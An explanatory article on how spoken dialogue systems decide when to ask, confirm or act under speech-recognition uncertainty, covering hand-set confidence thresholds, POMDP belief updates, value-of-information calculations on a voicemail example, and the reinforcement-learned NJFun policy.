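# When to Ask, Confirm or Act: Learned Dialogue Policies Under Uncertain User Intent

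## What can a dialogue system do when it is unsure what the user wants?

A spoken dialogue system is a program that carries out a task by talking with a person, often over the telephone. Callers use such systems to check a bank balance, find an airline gate or ask whether a train is on time. Each caller has a user goal (also called an intent), which is what the caller wants, such as a flight from Boston to London on 15 March. The system cannot observe that goal and has only the output of a speech recognizer, which is often wrong. After every answer, it must therefore confirm what it heard, ask again or act.

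A dialogue policy is the rule a system uses to choose whether to ask, confirm or act. In industry, designers write the policy by hand. From about 2000, researchers at several laboratories began to compute or learn it instead, treating a conversation as a series of decisions in which every question and every mistake is penalized. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, dates the first experiments, on toy systems, to 2000–2005, and by 2010 a few research laboratories had put such systems into public use. Agents built on language models now face the same choice, since they may receive a request word for word and still be unsure what the person meant.

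### Four ways to go on

Suppose a caller to a flight-booking line names a departure city and the speech recognizer returns "Boston". The system can ask, "Are you leaving from Boston?" This is an explicit confirmation, a question that only checks a guess. It takes a full turn before the system can move on to the destination, and repeating this for four or five details can become tedious. But the reply is easy to process, because most callers answer with some form of yes or no, which recognizers handle far better than city names.

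The system can also confirm implicitly, by stating its guess while asking the next question: "Ok, Boston. And where to?" If Boston is right, the caller answers "London" and the check adds only two words. If Boston is wrong, the caller has to notice the error, set aside the new question and correct a detail the system is no longer asking about. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide from a maker of speech recognizers, warns that the caller may miss the error, feel unsure how to correct it, or be reluctant to correct it.

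Re-asking means repeating or rephrasing the question without offering a guess, as in "Sorry, which city are you leaving from?" It takes a turn, as an explicit confirmation does, and the system usually discards the recognizer's first result. Re-asking is reasonable if a passing lorry drowned out the answer, but not if the city is missing from the recognizer's vocabulary, because the second attempt will fail for the same reason.

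Finally, the system can act, which means committing to the current guess and carrying out the task: "Alright, I'm issuing a ticket from Boston to London." Acting costs no turns at all, and the risk is a wrong ticket. Every successful call ends this way, so a policy only ever settles when to act and how much to ask first. (Anything the system asks to find out what the user meant or wants, confirmations included, is a clarifying question.)

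*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) reproduces a call that shows these risks. The caller was using the Communicator, a telephone travel planner at Carnegie Mellon University, and wanted to leave from Urbana Champaign. The recognizer returned "okay in that same pay", the system re-asked, and the recognizer returned more nonsense. When asked a third time, the caller gave up and said "Chicago". Re-asking produced a usable answer, but only because the caller changed the departure city.

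The same call then went wrong in a second way. The caller named Huntsville as the destination, which was not in the vocabulary, and the recognizer returned "Seoul". The system implicitly confirmed Seoul and asked for the day of travel. The caller objected and named Birmingham, but the system extracted only that the trip was in the afternoon. It offered a Korean Airlines flight to Seoul, and after one more attempt at correction it moved the date to a Saturday and offered Seoul again. One call shows only that this can happen, and Bohus measured separately how often callers correct a wrong confirmation. But corrections are generally harder to recognize because frustrated people change how they speak, often over-articulating. Bohus cites studies in which recognizers misrecognized corrections two to three times as often as other utterances.

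### Why the doubt would not go away

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts word error rates for speech recognizers at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as public places and cars, even after decades of steady progress. Williams's figures for three grammars in commercial AT&T systems show where the errors came from. A grammar is the set of words and phrases that the recognizer can return for a given question.

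| | Yes/no | City and state | "How may I help you?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct intents covered | 2 | about 30,000 | about 250 |
| Utterances inside the grammar | 92.3% | 91.0% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy on those utterances | 99.8% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on all utterances | 92.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Correct accepts | 89.6% | 60.3% | 73.3% |
| False accepts | 1.8% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

For yes/no questions, the recognizer was almost perfect when callers gave an expected answer. It still got about one utterance in thirteen wrong, because some callers said something else, such as "Yes and I'm leaving tomorrow", spoke to a colleague, or said nothing while a television played. Better recognition of "yes" and "no" would not have fixed these errors. With city names, the recognizer also had to tell thousands of similar-sounding items apart. The open question covered only about 250 intents, but callers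 could phrase them any way they liked, and more than 13% of what they said fell outside the grammar.

Errors of this size compound over a call. If a booking needed four details, each recognized as well as city and state were, and the errors were independent, all four would be right in about 36% of calls. A system that acted on what it first heard would therefore sell the wrong ticket in most calls. In real calls to the Communicator, Bohus reports, 32% of utterances contained an understanding error, 66% of sessions had at least one, and 26% of all sessions broke down completely as a result. He lists four other systems with error rates between 25% and 36%.

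Recognizers give each result a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. If every correct result scored 1.0 and every error 0.0, a system could separate them with any threshold in between. Real scores spread over the whole range, with right and wrong results mixed together at most levels. This is a problem even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Of ten results that each score 0.6, six are right on average and four are wrong, but a threshold has to accept or reject all ten. Raising the threshold keeps out more errors but also rejects more correct results. Williams plots this tradeoff for one question in a deployed AT&T system, and no point on the curve accepts all the right results and none of the wrong ones.

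The last two rows of the table show the downside of this trade-off in practice. The recognizer got city and state right 77.6% of the time, but the correct-accept rate was only 60.3%, so the system failed to accept a right answer in at least 17 of every 100 utterances. (Slides from a talk the same year, *Spoken dialog systems as an application of POMDPs* (Williams, 2010), label this row as accepted utterances, with false accepts in brackets. On that reading the loss was larger.) Even at that strictness, the system accepted some wrong answers. The system that used the open question accepted a larger share of both right and wrong answers.

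### "Athens in Akron"

The effect of a single accepted error is clearest in another Communicator call. Bohus and Rudnicky (2002) first published it in *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation*, and Williams later discussed it. The system asked whether the caller was a registered user, and the caller said no. The system then asked for the caller's full name. The caller gave it, but the recognizer returned "Athens in Akron".

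The system did not question this result. Its next prompt noted that there is an Athens in Georgia and another in Greece, and asked which destination the caller wanted. This clarifying question would have been sensible if the caller had said "Athens", but that was the point in doubt. The caller answered "Neither", which the recognizer returned correctly, but the system apologized for not catching the answer and repeated the question. With no other way forward, the caller said "Georgia". The recognizer got this right too, but it didn't help because the caller did not mean it. The system then confirmed implicitly, announcing a flight from Athens and asking where the caller wanted to go, although it had earlier treated Athens as the destination. When the caller said "Start over", the system asked for confirmation, and the caller said yes.

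The conversation took nine turns to get from the misrecognized name to that "yes", and was then back where it began. The system asked for explicit confirmation only once, for "start over", a request it had recognized correctly. Asking "Are you flying to Athens?" three exchanges earlier would probably have solved the problem.

The recognizer still made errors after the restart. When the system asked for a departure city, the caller said "Hamilton, Ontario", but the recognizer returned "Hilton Ontario". The system asked again, got "Hilton" again, and asked a third time. The caller then settled for Toronto.

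Bohus and Rudnicky attribute the failure to the system accepting its inputs without question and having no way to assess how well the conversation was going. Until then, the Communicator's only safeguard had been a rule of thumb that flagged an utterance when its parse was badly fragmented. Such a rule can catch incoherent strings of words, but it is much less likely to catch two city names in a well-formed phrase. For Williams, the call raises design questions without obvious answers. Should the system have confirmed Athens explicitly, required a higher score, or ignored a place name given in reply to a question about a person's name?

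### Thresholds set by hand

The standard method in industry was to compare a confidence score with two thresholds. In an example from Nuance's *Using confidence scores*, the system asks for a date of birth. If the result scores below 0.5, the system rejects it and usually asks again. From 0.5 to 0.75, it plays the date back and asks whether it is right. Above 0.75, it moves to the next question. A designer can raise the minimum for a single field, such as a password. Other vendors' tools worked similarly. For example, Microsoft's *Supported Features in VoiceXML Applications* also gives 0.5 as the default score below which the system rejects a result. Bohus describes a finer version that splits the middle band, with implicit confirmation for medium-high scores and explicit confirmation for medium-low ones. Many systems handled repeated failures with a rule known as "three strikes and you're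 out", trying three different recovery prompts before transferring the caller to a human operator.

Nuance warns that false acceptances remain possible however high the upper threshold is, and recommends an explicit confirmation before the application uses what the caller said. But according to Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation*, the default confirmation strategy in its design tool is "Never", which makes the system accept every result in the middle band without a check.

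Bohus, who wrote his thesis on error recovery, thought simple thresholds were generally good enough for choosing between kinds of confirmation, given some tuning. He thought the harder problem with misunderstandings was detecting them. But a cut-off of 0.75 implies some view of how bad a wrong birth date is compared with one more question, and nobody has written that view down, so nobody can check the number against it. Williams says designers are often making educated guesses. Thresholds also apply to one result at a time, and only to the recognizer's top guess, so two weak results that agree count for no more than two that conflict.

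A person also has to foresee each situation. Williams estimates that a large commercial design might take 100 pages of flowchart to cover perhaps 1,000 dialogue situations. A practical system may have 10 billion possible things to say at each step. The Communicator's plan evidently had no entry for a caller who was asked which Athens they meant and said neither.

### The decision problem written out

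To replace these guesses, researchers needed a model that represents both the penalty for asking a question and the doubt about the user's goal as numbers. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), which models step-by-step decisions when the current state is known. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities once the current state is given. In a small travel system that Williams describes, the reward is +10 for printing the right ticket, −10 for printing the wrong one, and −1 for each question.

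A policy, written π, says which action to take in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the whole conversation,

$$E\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters.

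A dialogue system built as an MDP keeps a single hypothesis about the user's goal in its state and updates it with each new recognition result. After the fourth turn of the Athens call, the state would contain Athens, with no record that this might be wrong.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the MDP to cases where the system cannot observe the state directly. It adds a set of observations, a probability for each observation given the hidden state and the last action, and a starting distribution over the states. In dialogue, the hidden state includes the user's goal, and the observation is whatever the recognizer returns. The system keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the conversation might be in. The policy maps belief states to actions, so the choice between confirming Boston and issuing the ticket can depend on whether Boston has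 probability 0.6 or 0.97.

After each turn the system revises the belief state by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \eta \, P(o' \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state before the turn, $s'$ is a possible state after it, $a$ is the action the system has just taken, and $o'$ is the observation that followed. The old probability of $s$ is $b(s)$, and the new probability of $s'$ is $b'(s')$. The term $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Multiplying it by $b(s)$ and summing over every $s$ gives the probability of $s'$ before the system takes the new observation into account. The term $P(o' \mid s', a)$ is the chance of getting this observation if $s'$ is the true state. The constant η is one divided by the total probability of the observation, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

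Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caller's departure city is either Boston or Austin, each with probability 0.5, and that the caller's goal stays fixed. The system asks for the city, and the recognizer returns "Austin". It returns "Austin" 70% of the time when the caller is leaving from Austin and 20% of the time when the caller is leaving from Boston. Multiplying each by the starting probability gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for Austin and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for Boston, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives Austin a probability of 0.78. If the system asks again and gets "Austin" a second time, the same calculation raises that probability to 0.92. If it gets "Boston" instead, and the error rates are symmetrical, each city returns to 0.5. The system uses both answers in either case.

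For dialogue, both Williams and Young and colleagues split the hidden state into three parts: the user's goal $g$, what the user actually said in the latest turn $u$, and the history of the conversation so far $h$. In Williams's version the update becomes

$$b'(g',u',h') = \eta \, P(o' \mid u') \sum_{g,u,h} P(g' \mid g,h,a)\, P(u' \mid g',h,a)\, P(h' \mid u',g',h,a)\, b(g,u,h)$$

with a prime marking the value after the turn. $P(o' \mid u')$ describes the recognizer: how often it returns this result when the caller says that. $P(g' \mid g,h,a)$ allows for a change of goal, as when the caller who wanted to leave from Urbana Champaign gave up and said "Chicago". $P(h' \mid u',g',h,a)$ keeps the record of what the system has already asked and confirmed. Designers estimate these models from recorded calls, and Williams puts the number needed at a few hundred or fewer.

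The remaining term, $P(u' \mid g',h,a)$, is the probability that a caller with this goal would give this reply to what the system has just asked. Very few people reply with a pair of cities when asked for their full name, so the model would give that reply a tiny probability even for a caller who did want to fly to Athens. It is more likely that the caller gave a name and the recognizer garbled it, so "Athens in Akron" would have shifted the belief about the destination only a little, by an amount that depends on the numbers in the model.

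## How does a price on each question become a rule for when to ask?

A system cannot choose what to do from its belief state alone. A guess that is 65% likely to be right is good enough for some acts and far too weak for others, depending on how bad a mistake would be. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, Williams and Young (2007) combine beliefs with penalties in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

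A voicemail system has just played a message, and the caller wants either to save it or to delete it. Before the caller speaks, the system gives "save" a probability of 0.65 and "delete" 0.35. It can save the message, delete it, or ask the caller, and the reward depends on what the caller wants:

| | Caller wants to save | Caller wants to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | −1 | −1 |
| Save | +5 | −10 |
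| Delete | −20 | +5 |

A wrong delete carries twice the penalty of a wrong save, which makes sense because a caller can still delete a saved message later. If the system asks, the recognizer returns "delete" for 20% of the callers who want to save and "save" for 30% of the callers who want to delete.

### Three regions on a line

With only two possible goals, the whole belief state fits in one number, the probability $b$ that the caller wants to save. Every belief is a point on a line from 0 (certainly delete) to 1 (certainly save). The expected reward of each act is then easy to write down:

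$$\text{save: } 5b - 10(1-b) = 15b - 10 \qquad\qquad \text{delete: } -20b + 5(1-b) = 5 - 25b$$

The two are equal at $b = 0.375$. A system that could not ask would save above that point and delete below it. It would save a message if the chance that the caller wanted to keep it was above 37.5%, but would delete one only if the chance that the caller wanted it deleted was above 62.5%. This asymmetry comes entirely from the penalties. If the penalty for a wrong delete were 10, as it is for a wrong save, the dividing point would be 0.5.

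When the belief $b$ that the caller wants to save is near 0.375, saving and deleting both have an expected reward of about −4.4, while asking a question subtracts only 1. Suppose the system may ask once and must then do whatever the recognizer returns. On average, this earns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 for a caller who wants to save and 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 for one who wants to delete. Weighting these by the belief and subtracting 1 for the question gives $-0.5 - 0.5b$. This total is always negative, but it changes little with $b$, whereas the expected reward for acting at once falls steeply as the system becomes less sure. Asking therefore has the higher expected reward when $b$ is between about 0.22 and 0.61.

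The middle region widens if the system may ask again after hearing the answer. For a single message, with no discounting, the boundaries fall here:

| Questions allowed | Delete if $b$ is below | Save if $b$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| One | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.14 | 0.75 |

The system asks when its estimate falls between the two numbers in each row. With no limit on questions, it saves once it is about 75% sure the caller wants to save, but it deletes only once it is about 86% sure the caller wants to delete.

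These boundaries closely resemble the two hand-set thresholds in Nuance's date-of-birth example, but they follow from the rewards and the recognizer's error rates, so a designer who thinks 0.75 is too cautious has to say which of those numbers is wrong. Someone still has to choose the rewards, and changing the penalty for asking a question moves every boundary in the table except those in the top row.

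### One call, three questions

Williams and Young follow a caller through this policy. The system starts at 0.65, which is inside the asking region, so it asks. The recognizer returns "delete". By Bayes' rule, saving now has a weight of 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 and deleting has a weight of 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, which gives

$$b = \frac{0.13}{0.13 + 0.245} = 0.347$$

Deleting is now the likelier goal, at about 65%. That is well short of 86%, so the system asks again, and this time the recognizer returns "save":

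$$b = \frac{0.347 \times 0.8}{0.347 \times 0.8 + 0.653 \times 0.3} = 0.586$$

After one answer each way, the belief has not returned to 0.65, because "delete" is the stronger evidence. The recognizer returns "delete" 3.5 times as often for callers who want to delete as for callers who want to save (0.7 against 0.2). The same ratio for "save" is only about 2.7 (0.8 against 0.3). The system asks a third time, hears "save" again, and reaches

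$$b = \frac{0.586 \times 0.8}{0.586 \times 0.8 + 0.414 \times 0.3} = 0.791$$

This is above 0.75, so it saves the message. The caller did want to save it, and the first "delete" was a recognition error.

Three questions at −1 each and a correct save at +5 give the dialogue a total reward of 2. Williams and Young's figure shows 7 because it uses 10 for the final save, while their table of rewards lists 5.

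Saving the message immediately would have earned the full 5 in this call. But only 65 callers in 100 want to save, and the system had no information yet about this one. Saving immediately for every caller loses an average of 0.25 per message. A system that acted on the first answer would have deleted a message this caller wanted, for a total of −21.

### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, worked out how to price an answer in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was reacting to attempts to use Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, learning that either has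 happened gives you the same amount of information. Howard argued that such a measure cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because it leaves out the consequences.

His alternative was to compare two expected rewards, one for a person who gets the information before choosing and one for a person who has to choose without it. The difference is the value of information. For a question, it is

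$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_{o} P(o)\,\max_{a} E\left[R(s,a) \mid o\right] \;-\; \max_{a} E\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $o$ runs over the answers the recognizer might return, $a$ over the acts the system could take, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for act $a$ when the true goal is $s$. The right-hand term is the value of the best act now. The left-hand term is the average value of the best act after each possible answer, weighted by the chance of that answer. The formula leaves out the price of the question. A system that will act straight after the answer asks only when the value the formula gives is higher than that price.

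At the start of the voicemail call, the best act is to save, which is worth −0.25. If the system asks, it hears "save" with probability 0.625, which takes the belief to 0.832 and makes saving worth 2.48. It hears "delete" with probability 0.375, which takes the belief to 0.347. The better act there is to delete, but this is still worth −3.67, because one time in three the caller wanted the message. The average is

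$$0.625 \times 2.48 + 0.375 \times (-3.67) = 0.175$$

The value of information is 0.175 − (−0.25) = 0.425. The question carries a penalty of 1, so asking and then acting is worth 0.175 − 1 = −0.825 overall, and a system that plans only that far ahead should save the message without asking.

Howard also asked how much it would be worth to consult a clairvoyant, who always gives the true answer. In the voicemail problem, a clairvoyant would guarantee the system a reward of 5, which is 5.25 more than it can expect without one. No question or series of questions can be worth more than this. Howard used the figure as a benchmark for real experiments, much as engineers judge real engines against an ideal one. With this recognizer, one question is worth about 8% as much as perfect information.

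His example was a company bidding for a contract. The company's costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs would add only 1/96 to that profit. Learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it, although that bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs. Knowing the rival's bid helps much more because the company can then decide whether to win the contract.

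In the voicemail system, a question can also reveal about the same amount at two probabilities but be worth much more at one of them. When the probability that the user wants to save the message is 0.65 or 0.347, the system is almost equally unsure, because the more likely goal has a probability of about 65% in both cases. The information gain from asking, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, is about 0.18 bits at 0.65 and 0.17 bits at 0.347. But the question is worth 0.425 at 0.65 and 3.99 at 0.347. At 0.65 the system is leaning towards saving, and saving by mistake has a smaller penalty than deleting by mistake. At 0.347 it is leaning towards deleting, and an answer can prevent a loss of 20.

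### When every answer leads to the same act

A question is worth nothing if the system would act the same way whatever the answer. Suppose the system has asked once and heard "save", so its belief that the user wants to save the message is 0.832. If it asked again and heard "save", the belief would rise to 0.930, and it would save the message. If it heard "delete", the belief would fall to 0.586, and if it then had to act, it would still save the message, because deleting is better only below 0.375. Saving is worth 3.94 in the first case and −1.21 in the second. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average is exactly what saving was worth before the question, 2.48, so the system would lose 1 by asking.

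Kaelbling et al. (1998) explain that the expected reward of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and the value of choosing the best plan is the upper edge of all the lines. For the voicemail system with no questions, this edge is a V with its lowest point at a belief of 0.375. A question replaces the current belief with one of two others, one on each side, whose weighted average is the current belief. The expected value after the question is therefore a point on the straight line that joins the V at those two beliefs. If the two beliefs are on different arms, the line passes above the V, and the vertical gap at the current belief is the value of information. If they are on the same arm, the line lies along it and the gap is zero.

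For the same reason, information never has a negative value in this calculation. The system can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway, so it can lose only the price of the question. (This assumes that its probabilities are right. A system that thinks its recognizer is more accurate than it really is can be talked out of a good decision.)

### Planning further ahead

The value of one question at the start is 0.425, less than half its price. One-step look-ahead values a question as if the system had to act straight after the answer, so under that rule the system would save immediately. But the best policy asks at 0.65, as Williams and Young's system did, because the system can ask again after an answer of "delete".

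In the one-step calculation, the system that hears "delete" has to act at 0.347, where its better option is worth −3.67. If it may ask once more, it hears "save" with probability 0.473, saves the message, and expects −1.21. It hears "delete" with probability 0.527, which takes the belief to 0.132, where deleting is worth 1.71. After the price of the second question, the average is

$$0.473 \times (-1.21) + 0.527 \times 1.71 - 1 = -0.67$$

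This is still a loss, but it is 3 better than acting at once. If the recognizer returns "save" first, the system doesn't need a second question, for the reason in the previous section, and it saves the message for 2.48. So the value of asking at the start, with a second question available, is

$$0.625 \times 2.48 + 0.375 \times (-0.67) - 1 = 0.30$$

Saving now is worth −0.25, asking once and then acting is worth −0.825, and asking with the option of a second question is worth about +0.30. Allowing a third question raises the figure to 0.37, and with no limit it is about 0.55. The same comparison at each point of Williams and Young's call looks like this:

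| Belief in "save" | Save now | Delete now | Ask once, then act | Ask, with no limit on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.650 | −0.25 | −11.25 | −0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.347 | −4.80 | −3.67 | −0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.586 | −1.21 | −9.65 | −0.79 | 0.23 |
| 0.791 | 1.86 | −14.76 | 0.86 | 1.52 |

One-step look-ahead is wrong only in the first of the four rows. That error is serious, because a system that saves every message without asking never reaches the other three.

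If the system starts at 0.70, a single question is worth exactly zero, because one answer of "delete" only lowers the belief to 0.40, and the system would still save the message. Two answers of "delete" in a row would lower it to 0.16, and the system would delete. The chance to change its decision this way is worth about 1.5 before subtracting the price of the questions. The system always asks the first question but asks the second only after hearing "delete", which happens in 35% of calls, so the expected price is 1.35. It should therefore ask the first question, even though that question is worth nothing on its own, because it may lead to a second one that is worth a lot.

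Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that this can happen even in simple models where each answer depends only on the hidden state, as in the voicemail problem. Many measures of an observation's value have diminishing returns, meaning that each new observation helps less the more a system already has. With such a measure, a system that takes the best next observation each time is guaranteed at least 63% of the greatest possible value. The value of information does not always have diminishing returns, because a system may need several observations before it has enough evidence to change its action.

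*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes the same problem in diagnostic programs. A program that evaluates one test at a time may stop gathering evidence even when a pair of tests would be worth more than it costs. (This one-step look-ahead is usually called "myopic".) The proposed remedy is to evaluate sets of tests when no single test is worth doing. This takes much less computation than considering every possible sequence, but it can still miss a worthwhile plan. In the voicemail problem at 0.65, a fixed pair of questions is worth 1.92 and costs 2, so a program that evaluated the pair as a bundle would also refuse to ask. Asking is worthwhile only because the system can skip the second question after a reassuring answer, which lowers the expected cost to 1.375.

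*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives an example with measurements instead of questions. A program has to choose between an item with a known value of 1 and an item with an uncertain value, estimated at around 0. It can measure the uncertain item any number of times for a tiny fee each time, but the measurements are very noisy. A program that considers one measurement at a time calculates that the first is not worth the fee, and takes the known item. Several measurements together would be worth their fees, because the value added by each extra measurement rises up to the third and then falls.

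In all these cases, one piece of evidence is too weak to change the decision. One-step look-ahead is much safer when a single answer is usually enough to decide. If the voicemail recognizer never made mistakes, one question would be worth 5.25, and further planning would not change the decision to ask.

### The cost of looking further

Planning ahead means comparing whole plans, and the number of plans grows extremely quickly with the number of questions allowed. The voicemail system only has to find out which of two things the user wants. Each of its plans is either an act or a question followed by another plan for each of the two possible answers. There are two plans with no questions, six with up to one question, 38 with up to two, 1,446 with up to three, and more than two million with up to four.

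Almost none of these plans matter. Of the 38 plans with up to two questions, only five are best at any point on the line:

- Below 0.16, delete the message.
- From 0.16 to 0.37, ask, and delete if the answer is "delete", but ask again if it is "save".
- From 0.37 to 0.50, ask once and do what the answer says.
- From 0.50 to 0.72, ask, and save if the answer is "save", but ask again if it is "delete".
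- Above 0.72, save the message.

The opening belief of 0.65 falls in the fourth region. The system accepts the more likely answer and checks the less likely one, although nobody wrote a rule about unlikely answers.

Exact solution methods try to find the useful plans without listing all the others. The algorithm that Kaelbling et al. describe builds a set of good plans one at a time. It takes a plan from the set, changes what that plan does after one observation, and searches for a belief at which the changed plan would beat everything found so far. If there is one, the algorithm adds the best plan for that belief to the set. When no such change helps at any belief, the set is complete. The search is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but the number of useful plans can become very large. In a flight-booking system with thousands of cities, the beliefs cover far more than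 a single line, so dialogue researchers mostly used approximations.

The finished policy can be much simpler than the calculation behind it. Kaelbling et al. illustrate this with the tiger problem, which has the same structure as the voicemail problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one at random is worth −45. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5 because the penalty is so large. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 97% and makes opening the right-hand door worth about 6.7.

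Kaelbling et al. find that an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is does best in the long run by listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. The agent can follow this rule by keeping count, without calculating a probability, because two sounds from opposite sides cancel out exactly. In the voicemail problem, "delete" counts for more than "save", so the evidence doesn't cancel, but the opening moves are just as easy to write down. The agent saves after a first "save", deletes after two answers of "delete" in a row, and asks a third time if "delete" is followed by "save".

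These rules hold only for the error rates used to compute them. When Kaelbling et al. reduce the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the agent needs a higher count before it acts, because each sound is weaker evidence. A voicemail system on a noisier line would likewise need more answers before it deleted anything, until the answers became too unreliable to be worth asking for.

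## What did a system trained on real callers learn about confirming?

Williams and Young could work out the voicemail policy by hand because they had set the recognizer's error rates and the rewards. The designer of a real telephone service rarely knows how often callers will give a usable answer or what they will do after the system mishears them. The designer can instead let the system try different choices on callers, record what follows, and compute a policy from the records. Improving a policy from the rewards that follow its actions is called reinforcement learning.

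Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini first treated a dialogue policy as the solution to an MDP in 1997, according to Frampton and Lemon (2009) in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. With Wieland Eckert, they then trained an air travel system by having it talk to a user simulator, a program that plays the caller. The system learned to ask for origin, destination and airline, search for flights, and drop a requirement if the search found nothing. It learned nothing about confirming, because the simulator never produced a recognition error and confirming was not among the six available actions.

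ELVIS, a system for listening to email over the telephone, learned from real callers, but it learned nothing about when to confirm because confirming was not one of its choices. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) describes how 73 users made 219 calls while ELVIS chose at random among ways of running the conversation, summarizing a folder and reading out messages. Six new users then tried the learned policy in 18 calls and were more satisfied than the training callers had been.

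### Three details and two kinds of choice

NJFun did have that choice. Researchers at AT&T Labs built it to help callers find things to do in New Jersey, and *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reported the first results. The system needed three details: a type of activity (nine kinds, from zoos to wineries), a town, and a time of day. It worked through them in that order, asked for each at most twice, and then searched 149 database entries. If it failed to get a detail, it searched as though any value would do.

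The designers fixed the obvious decisions and let the system learn two kinds. The first was how open a question to ask. NJFun could begin with "How may I help you?" and listen with a broad grammar, or it could ask for an activity name and listen only for activity names. When it had to re-ask, it could use a middle form, asking for one detail but inviting the caller to add others.

NJFun made its other decision whenever it had just obtained a value. It could confirm the value explicitly ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on without mentioning it.

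A policy needs a description of the situation to act on, and NJFun's consisted of seven features:

| Feature | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Greeting | Whether the system had greeted the caller |
| Detail | Activity, town, time, or all finished |
| Confidence | Low, middle or high, or the caller's yes or no to a confirmation |
| Value | Whether the system had a value for the current detail |
| Attempts | How often it had asked for the current detail |
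| Grammar | Broad or restrictive |
| History | Whether there had been trouble with an earlier detail |

These features allow 960 combinations, or states, but only 62 could occur in a call. In 42 of those 62 states, NJFun had two reasonable actions to choose from. Twelve of these choices were about how to ask a question, and the other 30 were about whether to confirm: six for the activity, twelve for the town and twelve for the time. Two options in each of 42 states give $2^{42}$ possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

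The description leaves out a lot, including which town the caller named and how well the recognizer had done over the whole call. The designers kept it small because every extra feature would have spread the same calls over more states. They also reduced the recognizer's score to three bands, each holding roughly a third of the utterances in their development data. A "high" score is therefore one in the top third, which doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

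### From 311 calls to a policy

The training callers were 54 AT&T employees not involved in the project. Each received six tasks on a web page, such as finding a museum near Morristown on a rainy afternoon, and called NJFun from the office. In each of the 42 choice states, the system picked one of its two actions at random, because learning required data on what happens after each. The designers worded the prompts so that every sequence of random choices would make sense to a caller.

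This produced 311 complete calls. NJFun opened 155 of them with the restrictive greeting and 156 with the open one. Only eight states, all near the end of the call, came up fewer than ten times.

The researchers built an MDP from these records by counting. They estimated the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ as the number of times this had happened divided by the number of times the system had taken $a$ in $s$. Each call ended with a reward of +1 if NJFun had searched for exactly the three details in the task, and −1 otherwise.

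The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q(s,a)$, then depends on the values of the states that may follow:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which the researchers set to 1 because other reasonable settings gave the same policy. They solved the equation by value iteration, which starts with arbitrary values for every state and action and repeatedly recomputes each one from the values of its successors until they all stop changing. Since the reward arrives only at the end of a call, its effect spreads backwards from the last choices to the greeting. The learned policy takes whichever action has the higher $Q$ in each state.

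Designers had usually compared whole policies by running a separate batch of test calls for each, which limited them to a handful. In the MDP, a call helps to estimate the effects of every choice the system made during it, whichever policies include that choice, so 311 calls could provide some evidence about trillions of policies.

### Where the policy confirmed

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) describe the learned policy most fully in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*. Under it, the system starts with the open greeting and becomes more directive only when it has to re-ask. When re-asking for the activity, it reads out the options and recognizes only those. It generally re-asks for the town by name but lets the caller add the time.

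Most of the policy's confirmations came at the lower confidence levels, as a designer would expect. For the activity, it confirmed low- and middle-confidence results and accepted high ones without a check. For the town and the time, it also accepted results below the top confidence level in some states, depending on the grammar it had used and whether there had been trouble earlier.

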